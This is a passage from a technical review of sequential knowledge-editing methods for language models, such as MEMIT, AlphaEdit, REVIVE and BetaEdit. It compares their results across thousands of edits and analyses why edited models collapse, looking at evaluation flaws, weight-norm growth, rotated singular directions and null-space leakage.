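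Scores were lower when Fang and colleagues used a different kind of reasoning test, MQuAKE, which asks questions that require combining an edited fact with others. GPT-J scored 5.03 with AlphaEdit, 3.77 with RECT and 3.35 with MEMIT. Prompting the model to reason step by step raised AlphaEdit's score only to 9.14. AlphaEdit still led, but the model could rarely use the edited facts in further reasoning.

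### Measuring changes to unrelated knowledge

The way a test collects answers can also inflate scores. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that single edits succeeded 38.5% of the time in a test closer to ordinary use, compared with 96.8% in earlier work. The main cause of the gap was teacher forcing, which feeds the model the earlier words of the correct answer when testing the next one, revealing part of the answer and its length.

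Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, found a similar problem with specificity. They put 2,000 of ZsRE's unrelated questions to the unedited Llama-3 and used another language model to judge its replies. Only about 33% of the replies agreed with the dataset's answers. With teacher forcing, Llama-3 predicted 40.6% of the answer tokens correctly for the questions it had got right, and 37.6% for those it had got wrong. The usual ZsRE specificity score therefore depends very little on whether the model knew the answer.

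Liu and colleagues propose comparing the model's next-token probabilities on each unrelated prompt before and after editing. One of their measures is KL divergence, which is zero if the probabilities have not changed and rises as the difference between them grows. Another is the share of prompts for which the most likely next token stays the same.

They then wrote 2,000 facts into Llama-3 with each editor in a single batch. The table gives results for CounterFact, then ZsRE.

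| Method | Usual specificity, % | KL divergence | Same top token, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 89.3 / 38.6 | 0 / 0 | 100 / 100 |
| MEMIT | 87.7 / 43.3 | 0.43 / 0.59 | 76.8 / 46.0 |
| PRUNE | 87.8 / 43.3 | 0.43 / 0.59 | 76.8 / 46.2 |
| RECT | 87.9 / 43.3 | 0.42 / 0.58 | 76.9 / 46.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 87.2 / 45.3 | 0.63 / 0.92 | 71.2 / 32.6 |

AlphaEdit matched MEMIT on CounterFact and beat it on ZsRE by the usual measure, but it changed the model's behaviour more than MEMIT did on both datasets by the new measures. Liu and colleagues attribute the larger change to the approximate null space. Their explanation is consistent with AlphaEdit's much lighter penalty on changes along directions just below its cut-off. The edits were made in a single batch, which makes the result easier to interpret because there were no earlier edits to protect and the history term could not affect it.

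RECT and PRUNE barely differed from MEMIT. PRUNE may have had little to compress, since the large singular values it targets cannot build up in a single update. This experiment therefore provides little evidence about how well either method works over a sequence of edits.

AlphaEdit's CounterFact specificity was 87.2% in this single batch, compared with 67.88% when Fang and colleagues wrote the same number of facts in twenty updates. This gap suggests that much of the damage to neighbouring facts builds up over successive updates. Part of the gap may instead come from the single batch's weaker edits, which had 77.2% generalization compared with 94.22% for the twenty updates.

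The new measures are more sensitive than the old ones. When Liu and colleagues raised MEMIT's λ, the weight on preserved knowledge, from 150 to 1.5 million, the usual CounterFact specificity rose only from 87.1% to 89.7%, while the share of prompts that kept the same top token rose from 74.1% to 95.4%. But a changed next token does not always mean a lost fact. An edited model might give the same answer in different words, or answer directly where it used to begin with a full sentence.

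Such changes of style probably explain part of the drift on ZsRE. Llama-3 matched the dataset's exact answers to unrelated questions 0.2% of the time before editing and 6.8% after AlphaEdit's edits, although none of those edits taught it the answers. It had probably learned to reply in the short form that ZsRE uses. The higher KL divergence shows that AlphaEdit changed the model's behaviour more than MEMIT did, but establishing how much knowledge the model lost would require a test that checks the meaning of its replies.

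## 2025 to January 2026: growing weights and rotated directions

AlphaEdit preserved Llama-3's general abilities through 3,000 edits in its original tests, but longer runs still ruined the model. The first explanations focused on the edited matrix. Some studies examined how much its weights had grown, and others examined whether its most important input and output directions had changed.

### Overfitted target values

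In February 2025, Gupta and colleagues posted the first version of a study later published at a conference as *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization*. They used MEMIT, AlphaEdit and EMMET (a version of ROME that can write batches) to write 10,000 CounterFact facts into GPT-2 XL, Llama-2 and Llama-3, 100 at a time. AlphaEdit ended with a combined score of 61.9 on Llama-3, where a ruined model scores about 50. It scored lower than plain MEMIT on the other two models, with 56.7 against 67.9 on Llama-2 and 69.2 against 74.2 on GPT-2 XL.

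Gradient descent finds the value vector before any weights change, and it continues long after the model gives the new answer. The unedited Llama-3 gave facts it already knew an average probability of 49%. After editing, it gave the new facts an average of 99% with EMMET, 77% with MEMIT and 75% with AlphaEdit. Gupta and colleagues call this overfitting and suspect that it contributes to the loss of general abilities.

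Their remedy stops the search as soon as the new answer is the most probable next token after every random prefix. Early stopping made editing 39% to 76% faster. It also raised AlphaEdit's efficacy on Llama-3 from 72.7% to 88.4% and its specificity from 52.9% to 56.5%. Both runs used the same projection and editing objective, so a good part of AlphaEdit's failure at 10,000 edits came from its target values.

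### Edited layers drown out the others

The second explanation is growth in the Frobenius norm of the edited matrices. The norm rose with every update, and after 10,000 edits to Llama-3 it was more than ten times its original value with MEMIT and double the original with AlphaEdit. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports the same steady rise for every editing method it covers and for ordinary fine-tuning restricted to a few layers.

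A matrix with larger weights returns larger outputs, and a language model adds the outputs of all its layers into one running sum. If a few layers' output vectors grow much longer, they dominate the total. Gupta and colleagues measured this on 30,000 Wikipedia examples. Before editing, the feed-forward part of Llama-3's layer 8, one of the five edited layers, supplied about 1% of the summed length of all contributions. That share rose to 7% after editing with AlphaEdit and almost 40% with MEMIT. With MEMIT, the five edited layers together supplied 85%.

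Gupta and colleagues call this "importance hacking". They argue that the edits succeed partly because the edited layers override the rest of the model, and that general abilities fail because they depend on the other layers, which now have little influence.

To test the idea, they added a penalty on the size of the change to MEMIT's objective, which gives

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(λK₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ + λₙI)⁻¹

The new term, λₙI, sets a minimum penalty on changes in every direction. MEMIT alone barely penalizes changes in directions where the preserved keys have only small components. AlphaEdit's formula already contains an identity matrix of this kind, which may be why adding the penalty to AlphaEdit helped much less. Gupta and colleagues combined this penalty with early stopping and named the method ENCORE. The table gives results for Llama-3 after 10,000 CounterFact edits, under the pairwise rule.

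| Editor | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 49.7 | 49.3 | 51.3 | 373 |
| MEMIT with early stopping | 65.8 | 57.6 | 50.3 | 561 |
| MEMIT with size penalty | 85.7 | 77.1 | 58.5 | 367 |
| ENCORE (both) | 88.8 | 78.2 | 60.1 | 524 |
| AlphaEdit | 72.7 | 63.4 | 52.9 | 466 |
| AlphaEdit with early stopping | 88.4 | 82.1 | 56.5 | 565 |

ENCORE clearly beat plain AlphaEdit without using a projection or a history term. It also kept the average score on six general tasks near its original level for all 10,000 edits. This fits the tests by Yang and colleagues in which AlphaEdit's regularizer mattered far more than its projection. When AlphaEdit also used early stopping, the two methods performed similarly on Llama-3, and AlphaEdit was slightly ahead on GPT-2 XL.

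Controlling the norm was not enough. With the size penalty alone, MEMIT recalled most of its edits, but its free text was as repetitive as before, and only early stopping reduced the repetition. In every row, specificity also stayed far below the unedited model's level of almost 90%.

### Why the norm keeps rising

In principle an edit can shrink a matrix as easily as enlarge it. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, derived the exact change for a simplified ROME-style edit, with C replaced by the identity matrix:

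‖W′‖² = ‖W‖² + (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²) / ‖k‖²

The norm grows only if the new value vector is longer than the one it replaces. In the earlier toy case, W = (2, 1, 1) returns 2 for the key (0.6, 0.8, 0), and ‖W‖² is 6. Raising that output to 3 increases ‖W‖² to 11, while lowering it to 1 reduces ‖W‖² to 3.

In real runs the new values were consistently longer, so each edit enlarged the matrix, and the larger matrix led to even longer target values for the next edit. Liu and colleagues show that such a loop produces roughly exponential growth, and their measurements of MEMIT on Llama-3 and GPT-J, with one fact per update, fit that curve well.

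This feedback also limits where the growth bounds in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* apply. Liu and colleagues assume that the gap between the intended and current outputs never exceeds a fixed size. Under this assumption, total growth is at most linear for editors without a history term. With a history term, the bound on each update shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of earlier edits, so total growth is at most logarithmic. That may help explain why AlphaEdit's norm only doubled. But if target values keep growing with the matrix, the assumption fails and neither bound holds.

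*Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* proposes rescaling each new value vector to a typical length from the unedited model, without changing its direction. On Llama-3, with CounterFact facts written one at a time, this delayed collapse from 400 to 1,500 edits for MEMIT and PRUNE, from 400 to 1,400 for RECT, and from 4,000 to more than 21,000 for AlphaEdit. Rescaling hardly affected single edits to an unedited model, so the delay was not a result of edits failing.

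### Which directions matter most

Norm growth treats all parts of a matrix alike. In January 2026, Zhang and colleagues published *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, which looks at direction instead. It starts from the singular value decomposition

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term takes the part of the input along the direction vᵢ, multiplies it by the singular value σᵢ, and writes the result along the output direction uᵢ. The terms are sorted from the largest singular value to the smallest, and Zhang and colleagues call the first ones dominant. They define the "energy" of a group of terms as its share of the sum of all singular values.

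Their first experiment rebuilt Llama-3's feed-forward matrices from only the dominant terms. Terms with 5% of the energy recovered about 62.6% of the original performance on four language-understanding tasks. That figure may overstate what these terms contributed, because a model can get a good part of the score on classification tasks like these by guessing, and because the rest of the model was intact. Running the model with the same matrices set to zero would show how much the terms contributed.

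A second experiment split the terms into ten groups of equal energy and added random noise of the same Frobenius norm to one group of input directions at a time. Noise on the top 20% of the energy sharply reduced performance, while noise on the bottom 30% had little or no effect.

On its own, this result could be explained by the layer's inputs. If they lie mostly along the dominant directions, noise there changes the outputs more, and a direction's importance depends on how much the inputs lie along it, as in AlphaEdit's theory. A companion test on output directions is harder to explain this way. If noise responds equally to all inputs and changes the output only along a chosen group of directions, it should move the output about as far whichever group is chosen. Yet noise along the dominant output directions again did much more damage, so the later layers seem to be especially sensitive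 to them.

The third experiment tracked how the directions changed during editing. MEMIT wrote 2,000 CounterFact facts into Llama-3 in 20 rounds of 100. After each round, Zhang and colleagues compared the terms holding the top 10% of the energy with the original ones. The dominant directions turned gradually and were nearly orthogonal to the originals by round 20, when recall and general abilities had almost entirely collapsed.

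AlphaEdit slowed this process but did not prevent it. Over 10,000 edits, the highest cosine similarity between the edited matrix's dominant directions and any original direction fell steadily, ending below 0.3. A value of 1 would mean that an original direction had survived unchanged.

### REVIVE removes updates by direction

REVIVE, the method that Zhang and colleagues built on these findings, filters the finished update from any editor:

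1. Decompose the weight matrix, and find the smallest number k of leading terms that hold a chosen share of the energy, by default 10%.
2. Write the update as a sum of pieces αᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ, each of which carries input direction j to output direction i.
3. Delete every piece with i ≤ k or j ≤ k, and add the rest to the weights.

A piece of the update is kept only if it avoids the dominant directions on both the input and output sides. An input along a dominant direction therefore produces exactly the same output as before, and the update never changes any output along a dominant output direction. This does not guarantee that whole facts are preserved, because a real key also has components along the unprotected directions.

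Like REVIVE, PRUNE decomposes a matrix, but it limits the size of the accumulated change regardless of its direction. In the earlier example of a matrix that stretches one direction by 10 and the other by 2, REVIVE protects the direction stretched by 10.

| Update | After PRUNE (base 2) | After REVIVE |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 0.5 to the factor of 10 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Adds 50 to the factor of 2 | 12.3 | 50 |

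PRUNE passes the small change along the important direction and compresses the large one elsewhere, whereas REVIVE blocks the small change and passes the large one. Like REVIVE, AlphaEdit chooses by direction, but it takes its protected directions from the keys of sampled text, restricts only the input side, and computes the projection once. REVIVE takes them from the weights and, in the published experiments, decomposes the current matrix again before each update. A direction that edits have made very large can therefore become dominant itself, and REVIVE then blocks further changes to it, which may help limit growth.

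An earlier method, SPHERE, applied the same idea only to the input side. As *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* describes, it removes or weakens the parts of an update that lie along the matrix's principal input directions. With 15,000 edits to Llama-3, scored by the first-place rule, adding SPHERE to AlphaEdit raised efficacy from 4.4% to 52.9% on CounterFact and from 86.6% to 90.0% on ZsRE.

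### Results after 10,000 edits

The main test of REVIVE used 10,000 facts, five times as many as the original comparison by Fang and colleagues, and wrote them in batches of 100. The table gives Llama-3's scores in per cent, first for each editor alone and then with REVIVE. Before editing, specificity was 31.8% on ZsRE and 89.7% on CounterFact.

| Editor | ZsRE efficacy | ZsRE specificity | CounterFact generalization | CounterFact specificity |
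|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 0.08 / 83.45 | 1.36 / 32.01 | 55.02 / 84.60 | 48.11 / 62.17 |
| PRUNE | 0.00 / 56.61 | 0.08 / 27.74 | 55.72 / 69.54 | 48.56 / 54.76 |
| RECT | 0.00 / 84.20 | 0.00 / 31.92 | 54.90 / 79.95 | 50.56 / 63.09 |
| AlphaEdit | 90.57 / 93.40 | 30.50 / 31.72 | 56.90 / 90.08 | 52.31 / 60.19 |

Without REVIVE, AlphaEdit was the only one of the four methods that still worked on ZsRE. On CounterFact, it and the others scored close to 50%, as a ruined model does. The SPHERE experiment shows the same difference between the datasets, so how long AlphaEdit keeps working depends heavily on the facts being edited. This is probably because CounterFact's false answers start with a very low probability and need larger changes, whereas the unedited model already gets over a third of the ZsRE answers right.

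The methods ranked in a similar order on general abilities. On tasks from the GLUE benchmark for language understanding, Llama-3 scored close to zero after 3,000 edits with MEMIT or RECT, and after 8,000 with AlphaEdit. With REVIVE added, the edited models kept an average of 86.34% of their original performance after 10,000 edits.

REVIVE helped most where the base editor had failed completely. AlphaEdit's gain of 2.8 points on ZsRE could be noise, since two reported runs of MEMIT with REVIVE at the same setting differ by 3.1 points. The benefit lasted through 20,000 CounterFact edits, after which AlphaEdit with REVIVE still had 97.5% efficacy and 87.2% generalization, although specificity had fallen to 57.7%. After MEND made 1,000 ZsRE edits to GPT-J one at a time, the model recalled none of them without REVIVE and 81.2% with it.

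AlphaEdit with REVIVE is still weak at preserving neighbouring facts. In a separate test with 3,000 edits to Llama-3, Zhang and colleagues compared it with DeltaEdit, a method that keeps each new edit orthogonal to earlier ones. On CounterFact, AlphaEdit with REVIVE generalized better, scoring 93.5% against DeltaEdit's 83.2%, but it preserved neighbouring facts less well, with a specificity of 64.4% against 78.7%. Adding REVIVE did not improve AlphaEdit's specificity.

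Protecting more of the matrix better preserves neighbouring facts but weakens the edits. When the protected share of energy rose from 5% to 30%, MEMIT's specificity with REVIVE increased from 59.7% to 71.9%, but generalization fell from 86.0% to 67.6%. The paper describes REVIVE as robust to this setting. That is a fairer description of efficacy, which fell by about six points.

PRUNE's zeros also need checking, because its results vary widely between research groups. Four of the five people who wrote the PRUNE paper also worked on *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2026). In that paper, after 4,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3, made one at a time, PRUNE recalled 78.9%, RECT 56.9% and AlphaEdit 90.2%. In the similar one-at-a-time test in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, PRUNE without the rescaling collapsed after 400 edits. In the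 SPHERE experiments, which also involved two of PRUNE's creators, PRUNE beat AlphaEdit in one case, recalling 47.9% against 42.0% after 5,000 ZsRE edits to Qwen2.5 7B. Differences in implementation or tuning seem a likely cause of the variation.

### Rotation and growth occur together

REVIVE also stopped the weights from growing. The table gives the norm of one edited matrix in GPT-J during 10,000 CounterFact edits.

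| Edits | MEMIT | MEMIT with REVIVE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 105.51 | 105.51 |
| 2,000 | 5,590.36 | 153.57 |
| 4,000 | 8,649.95 | 156.45 |
| 6,000 | 13,012.32 | 159.32 |
| 8,000 | 13,871.72 | 161.41 |
| 10,000 | 20,946.66 | 163.47 |

MEMIT's norm rose about 200-fold while the sum of the entries' absolute values rose less than sixfold, which means a very small share of the entries accounted for most of the norm's growth. The norm rose 53-fold over the first 2,000 edits and less than fourfold over the next 8,000, so its growth was not exponential over the whole run.

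It is hard to tell from these figures whether REVIVE succeeded by keeping the dominant directions fixed or by keeping the norm low, because it did both. Rescaling value vectors leaves the same question open, since shorter vectors also mean smaller updates, which rotate the matrix less.

Zhang and colleagues describe the damage to the dominant directions as "accompanying" collapse in their analysis of MEMIT, but call it a fundamental cause in an appendix. The timing does not clearly support the stronger claim. MEMIT's recall and Llama-3's general abilities deteriorated rapidly after round 10, whereas the overall similarity of the dominant terms dropped sharply only after about round 15. Individual directions had begun to turn earlier, though, so the damage could still have been a cause.

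When a matrix's dominant direction appears to have rotated, a new direction may also have replaced it as the largest. Suppose a matrix stretches three directions by 10, 3 and 2, and an edit adds a stretch of 50 along an equal mixture of the second and third. The dominant direction is now almost exactly that mixture, which is at right angles to the old one, but an input along the first direction still produces the same output. In a matrix with thousands of directions, the new dominant direction could mix so many that it has a low similarity to each original one, even though the old mapping survives. PRUNE's early results fit this explanation, since compressing the largest accumulated changes after 100 MEMIT edits restored Llama-2's abilities.

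The noise experiments are better evidence of causation, because the researchers chose the directions and held the size of the noise constant. They show that disturbing dominant directions can ruin an unedited model. Real updates are far from random, though, so they may not ruin models in this way.

MOSE, an editor by Xu and colleagues, comes closest to separating rotation from growth. It multiplies W by an orthogonal matrix R instead of adding an update, so W′ = RW. Because an orthogonal matrix turns vectors without changing their length, the output directions rotate while the norm, singular values and condition number stay the same. MOSE computes R to give the new facts their intended outputs and keep the preserved outputs close to what they were. After 4,000 single CounterFact edits, Llama-3 recalled 98.9% of them. Across the models and tasks in the study, MOSE retained 95.73% of general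 abilities.

A model can therefore still work after some rotation, although the high retention may mean that R turned the important directions very little. A stable norm does not guarantee that a model still works. Xu and colleagues also multiplied W by a series of random orthogonal matrices and confirmed that its norm and condition number barely changed. They did not test the resulting model, but such random rotations would scramble the layer's entire output.

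The total size of the weight change is also a poor guide when comparing editors. AlphaEdit only doubled the norm of Llama-3's edited matrices over 10,000 edits and still destroyed the model's general abilities, while MEMIT with REVIVE raised the norm of GPT-J's matrix by 55% and the model still recalled 97.6% of its edits. The direction of the change probably matters as well as its size, but it is less certain which directions need protection. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theoretical grounds for calling their energy threshold the best criterion. They studied only feed-forward layers and did not use the newer tests of whether edits disturb unrelated behaviour.

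## May 2026: the null space leaks, and edit history matters

AlphaEdit is designed to leave preserved knowledge unchanged, but this requires a null space that real models barely have. In May 2026, Liu and colleagues reported in *BetaEdit* that AlphaEdit changes the outputs for preserved keys and that the change grows as edits accumulate. They also found that the history term, which protects earlier edits, greatly helps keep the rest of the model working.

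### Why the exact null space is empty

The null space of K₀K₀ᵀ contains only the zero vector once the sample has as many linearly independent keys as a key has entries. Gupta and colleagues give that number as 6,400 for GPT-2 XL and 16,384 for GPT-J. The standard sample has about 2,700 times as many keys as the GPT-J number.

A large sample could still leave some directions unused if its keys kept using the same ones. When Gupta's group cut the sample to the theoretical minimum, some of Llama-2's matrices had no inverse, which suggests that its keys are highly correlated. But ten times the minimum was enough for reliable editing, and the full sample is far larger.

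To write a single fact, MEMIT must invert λK₀K₀ᵀ + k₁k₁ᵀ. The new key, k₁, adds only one direction, so in exact arithmetic the inverse exists only if the null space of K₀K₀ᵀ has at most one dimension. This must be true of any model in which MEMIT can write single facts. AlphaEdit gets thousands of permitted directions from the same matrix only because its cut-off counts lightly used directions as unused.

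### Measuring the leakage

Liu and colleagues define knowledge leakage as

‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖ = ‖ΔK₀‖

where Δ is the sum of all updates so far and the bars denote the Frobenius norm. With an exact null space, leakage would stay at zero. Over 2,000 sequential CounterFact edits to Llama-3, AlphaEdit's leakage grew steadily, with or without the history term, and often exceeded MEMIT's.

The earlier example with two preserved keys, (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0.1, 0), shows how small errors add up. With a cut-off of 0.01, one edit shifts the two outputs by about 0.065r in opposite directions, a leakage of 0.09r. A hundred such edits would leak 9.2r in total if they all shifted the outputs the same way, but typically about 0.9r if their signs were random.

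AlphaEdit can leak more than MEMIT because it applies a lighter penalty along directions just below the cut-off. With the settings in the *BetaEdit* experiments, MEMIT's penalty is heavier for all eigenvalues between about 0.0007 and 0.02.

Leakage also grows in proportion to the size of the update, so *FedAlphaEdit* instead measures the share of the update's norm that lies outside the permitted directions. That share is practically zero for AlphaEdit by construction. This measure cannot detect the leakage in *BetaEdit*, which occurs inside the permitted directions.

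### Why remembering edits protects other abilities

Adding the history term to an editor improved both its recall of edits and the model's MMLU score over 2,000 edits. The better recall is unsurprising, but the MMLU gain is harder to explain because the history term contains only the keys of edited facts.

Liu and colleagues explain it with a theorem. Under certain conditions, the total weight change after two or more edits has a smaller Frobenius norm with the history term than without it. The squared norm of the total has two parts:

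‖Δ₁ + … + Δ_T‖² = Σ‖Δₜ‖² + 2Σ⟨Δₛ, Δₜ⟩

The first sum covers the individual updates, and the second covers every pair of updates. ⟨Δₛ, Δₜ⟩ measures the overlap between two updates by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. The history term reduces these overlaps by making each new update nearly orthogonal to the keys of earlier edits. The proof sketch in the main text covers only the second sum.

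The theorem assumes that no two updates conflict, meaning every overlap is zero or positive. The toy case shows why this assumption matters. Suppose the editor first writes the edit with key (0, 0.6, 0.8), raising its output by 1, and then the edit with key (0.6, 0.8, 0). The table gives the norm of the total change, ignoring the preserved key.

| Change the second edit requires | No history term | First edit protected exactly |
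|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.72 | 1.52 |
| −1 | 1.02 | 1.52 |

Removing the overlap makes the total smaller in the first row, where the updates reinforce each other, and larger in the second, where they partly cancel.

The assumption probably doesn't hold for every pair of real edits. Hu's group found that overlaps between keys average zero, so many of them must be negative. The theorem's conclusion could still hold if, overall, the updates reinforce each other more than they cancel. The summed updates grew in the RECT and PRUNE measurements, which suggests that they do.

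A more direct explanation does not need this assumption. If all keys and target values stay fixed, MEMIT with a history term produces exactly the same final matrix as editing all the facts in a single batch. Before each new edit, the current matrix already minimises the combined error on the earlier edits and the preserved knowledge. Changing the matrix by Δ increases that error by exactly ‖ΔKₚ‖² + λ‖ΔK₀‖², the two protective terms in the objective.

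The history term therefore penalizes total leakage. Without it, each update is penalized separately, so ten updates that each leak one unit along the same direction receive a combined penalty of only 10. A single batch that leaks the same ten units would receive a penalty of 100, because the penalty is the square of the leakage.

In *The Labyrinth and the Thread*, Wang and colleagues build on this kind of equivalence between sequential and one-time editing. They conclude that stability comes from accounting for accumulated constraints and doesn't require special regularization or null-space operations. In their test with 10,000 edits, sequential editing that wasn't aligned with one-time editing raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, above 300,000. Scores on the GLUE language tasks fell to zero.

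The equivalence is only approximate in practice because editors compute each target value from the already edited model, and changes to lower layers alter the keys that reach higher layers. Target values can also grow with the weights, as described in the previous section. A history term cannot prevent this feedback, so long editing runs may still fail.

### Smaller updates are not enough

If the history term worked only by shrinking the weight change, other ways of shrinking it should work as well. Liu and colleagues tried three on Llama-3 over 2,000 CounterFact edits:

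- They doubled MEMIT's λ from 15,000 to 30,000.
- They replaced the keys of earlier edits in the history term with subject keys from randomly selected edits.
- They applied RECT to each update.

All three reduced the total weight change somewhat, but recall fell notably. The random-key test is the most informative because it adds the same kind of penalty as the real history term but applies it to the wrong directions. The history term's benefit evidently depends on which keys it contains.

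The RECT result is weaker evidence. Liu and colleagues describe RECT as keeping the largest entries of an update, but the original rule ranks entries by their change relative to the existing weight. If their code follows their description, they tested a different rule.

A small weight change does not guarantee that a model keeps its abilities either. The REVIVE experiments had already shown that the direction of a change matters too.

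### BetaEdit's two repairs

BetaEdit keeps AlphaEdit's projection and history term and makes two changes. First, it restores the penalty on changing preserved outputs, which AlphaEdit had dropped. Second, it extends the projection to the keys of earlier edits. Both repairs use the matrix

C = λ₁K₀K₀ᵀ + KₚKₚᵀ

where Kₚ again holds the keys of all earlier edits. The update is

Δ = RK₁ᵀP(λ₂I + (K₁K₁ᵀ + C)P)⁻¹

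with λ₂ = 10. P now projects onto the eigenvectors of C whose eigenvalues are below 0.02. Between refreshes of P, which come once every 1,000 edits, the penalty in the formula still protects the newest edits, though less strictly.

Setting the strength of the leakage penalty, λ₁, involves a trade-off. In runs of 5,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3, efficacy and specificity fell almost to zero when λ₁ was 0 or 10. At 10,000, specificity was high but the edits were less successful. Taken literally, the formula applies the cut-off to λ₁K₀K₀ᵀ, so λ₁ also affects which directions edits can use. With λ₁ = 500, a direction whose eigenvalue in K₀K₀ᵀ is 0.001 counts as 0.5, far above the cut-off. Raising λ₁ may therefore improve protection partly by closing off more directions.

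### Results over 10,000 single edits

Liu and colleagues compared editors on Llama-3 8B, GPT-J and Qwen3-4B, writing one fact per update. Their longest runs therefore made 10,000 updates, whereas writing as many facts in batches of 100 takes only 100. The table gives efficacy in per cent under the first-place rule after 300, 5,000 and 10,000 edits.

| Editor | Llama-3, CounterFact | GPT-J, CounterFact | Llama-3, ZsRE |
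|---|---|---|---|
| RECT | 84.0 / 0 / 0 | 82.0 / 0 / 0 | 86.0 / 0 / 0 |
| PRUNE | 88.0 / 0 / 0 | 87.0 / 0 / 0 | 90.0 / 0 / 0 |
| MEMIT with history term | 99.3 / 87.1 / 0 | 97.8 / 74.5 / 27.2 | 98.5 / 97.0 / 93.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 97.3 / 0 / 0 | 98.9 / 95.9 / 82.6 | 86.0 / 84.2 / 0 |
| BetaEdit | 96.8 / 89.0 / 73.2 | 98.8 / 96.6 / 86.0 | 98.0 / 97.4 / 96.6 |

RECT and PRUNE both ran without a history term, so their zeros do not show that their rules failed. BetaEdit also scored zero on all three models after 2,000 CounterFact edits when it ran without that term. A fair test would add RECT and PRUNE to MEMIT with a history term, as *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* did for 2,000 edits in batches.

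AlphaEdit and MEMIT both had the history term, so comparing them is more useful. On Llama-3, MEMIT lasted longer on both datasets. The result was similar on Qwen3, where MEMIT recalled 85.3% of 5,000 CounterFact edits and AlphaEdit recalled none. The order reversed on GPT-J, where AlphaEdit recalled 88.3% after 10,000 ZsRE edits and MEMIT recalled none. AlphaEdit's fixed projection is therefore not a reliable improvement on MEMIT's penalty when both methods include the history term.

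After 5,000 CounterFact edits, BetaEdit beat the better of MEMIT and AlphaEdit by only 1.9 points on Llama-3 and 0.7 on GPT-J. But it was the only editor in the study that still worked on Llama-3 and Qwen3 after 10,000 such edits.

BetaEdit kept the models usable, but they lost many of their correct answers about similar subjects. After 10,000 CounterFact edits, specificity fell from 21.8% to 10.2% on Llama-3 and from 14.0% to 3.8% on Qwen3.

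Llama-3's MMLU score held up better, falling from 60.1 after 300 CounterFact edits with BetaEdit to 57.4 after 10,000. Collapsed models scored 10.0, which is the macro-averaged F1 score of a model that answers every four-choice question with the same letter, if each letter is correct equally often. GPT-J scored about 25 even after few edits, which is what random guessing would give, so its MMLU results cannot show whether editing preserved its knowledge.

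### The repairs work together

The ablation experiments removed one repair at a time. The table shows efficacy after 5,000 edits, first for CounterFact and then for ZsRE. It also includes AlphaEdit, which has neither repair.

| Version | Qwen3 | GPT-J | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither repair (AlphaEdit) | 0 / 89.1 | 95.9 / 96.5 | 0 / 84.2 |
| Leakage penalty only | 0 / 92.7 | 96.2 / 96.4 | 0 / 0 |
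| Projection extended to edits only | 0 / 0 | 95.9 / 96.4 | 0 / 0 |
| Both repairs (BetaEdit) | 90.3 / 96.7 | 96.6 / 98.9 | 89.0 / 97.4 |

Llama-3 and Qwen3 needed both repairs to get through 5,000 CounterFact edits, while the repairs made little difference on GPT-J. On ZsRE, extending the projection without the leakage penalty was worse than using neither repair, possibly because protecting more keys exactly requires larger updates, which leak more into preserved knowledge. The penalty would counter that added leakage.

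That explanation does not cover the leakage penalty's result on Llama-3, where adding only the penalty to AlphaEdit lowered ZsRE efficacy from 84.2% to zero. The paper does not discuss this reversal. A collapse can turn a high score into zero within a short stretch of edits, so small differences in when each run collapsed may exaggerate the gap between the scores. Repeated runs would show how stable these results are.

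The projection also helped editors not based on AlphaEdit. When Liu and colleagues added it to MEMIT, EMMET and PMET (another MEMIT variant), all three remained effective through 10,000 CounterFact edits on GPT-J and Llama-3. In the Llama-3 test with 5,000 edits, BetaEdit failed unless it refreshed its projection during editing.

This kind of protection should eventually run out of directions, since each independent edit uses up one of Llama-3's 14,336. BetaEdit's CounterFact efficacy falls between 5,000 and 10,000 edits, which could be an early sign of this, although growing target values could also explain the decline. An experiment beyond 15,000 edits would test the limit more directly.

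### Edits that share a key

The history term works much less well when different edits have nearly the same key. In the first section's test with keys from the last token of the prompt, the term raised Llama-3's recall after 300 edits from 26.3% to 54.7%. With keys from the subject, recall was 96.8%. After 2,000 edits, recall was zero on all three models with last-token keys, but still between 95.6% and 98.0% with subject keys.

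Several edits about one person create the same difficulty even with subject keys. To isolate it, Dong, Shen and Xia (2025), in *MEMIT-Merge*, built two sets of 100 facts with the same relations and objects, such as a doctoral advisor. Every fact in one set was about "John Smith", while each fact in the other used a different name.

MEMIT wrote facts about different people almost perfectly, even in a batch of 100. When all the facts were about one subject, its success rate dropped sharply in batches of two and was below 50% with ten. This happens because one key cannot return two different values. If two facts share the key k but need the values v₁ and v₂, the least-squares compromise is their average, (v₁ + v₂)/2, which may produce neither answer.

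Dong and colleagues also reworded the prompts so that different text came before the subject. This moved the keys apart, because a key depends on everything up to the subject's last token, and editing then worked better. So editing gets worse as the keys get closer together, and the identical keys in the original prompts are the extreme case.

MEMIT-Merge searches for one value per subject that lets the model answer each question about that subject correctly. Later layers can then use the relation in the prompt to select the answer. The table gives success rates for a batch of 100 facts about John Smith.

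| Model | MEMIT | MEMIT-Merge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 30% | 55% |
| GPT-J | 27% | 51% |
| Llama-3 8B | 38% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31% | 67% |

The success rates above 90% that the abstract reports for MEMIT-Merge are for smaller batches. A single vector evidently cannot store the answers for 100 facts. Ordinary fine-tuning, which does not assign one value to each subject, scored 67% on Llama-3 when the facts shared one subject and 73% when their subjects differed.

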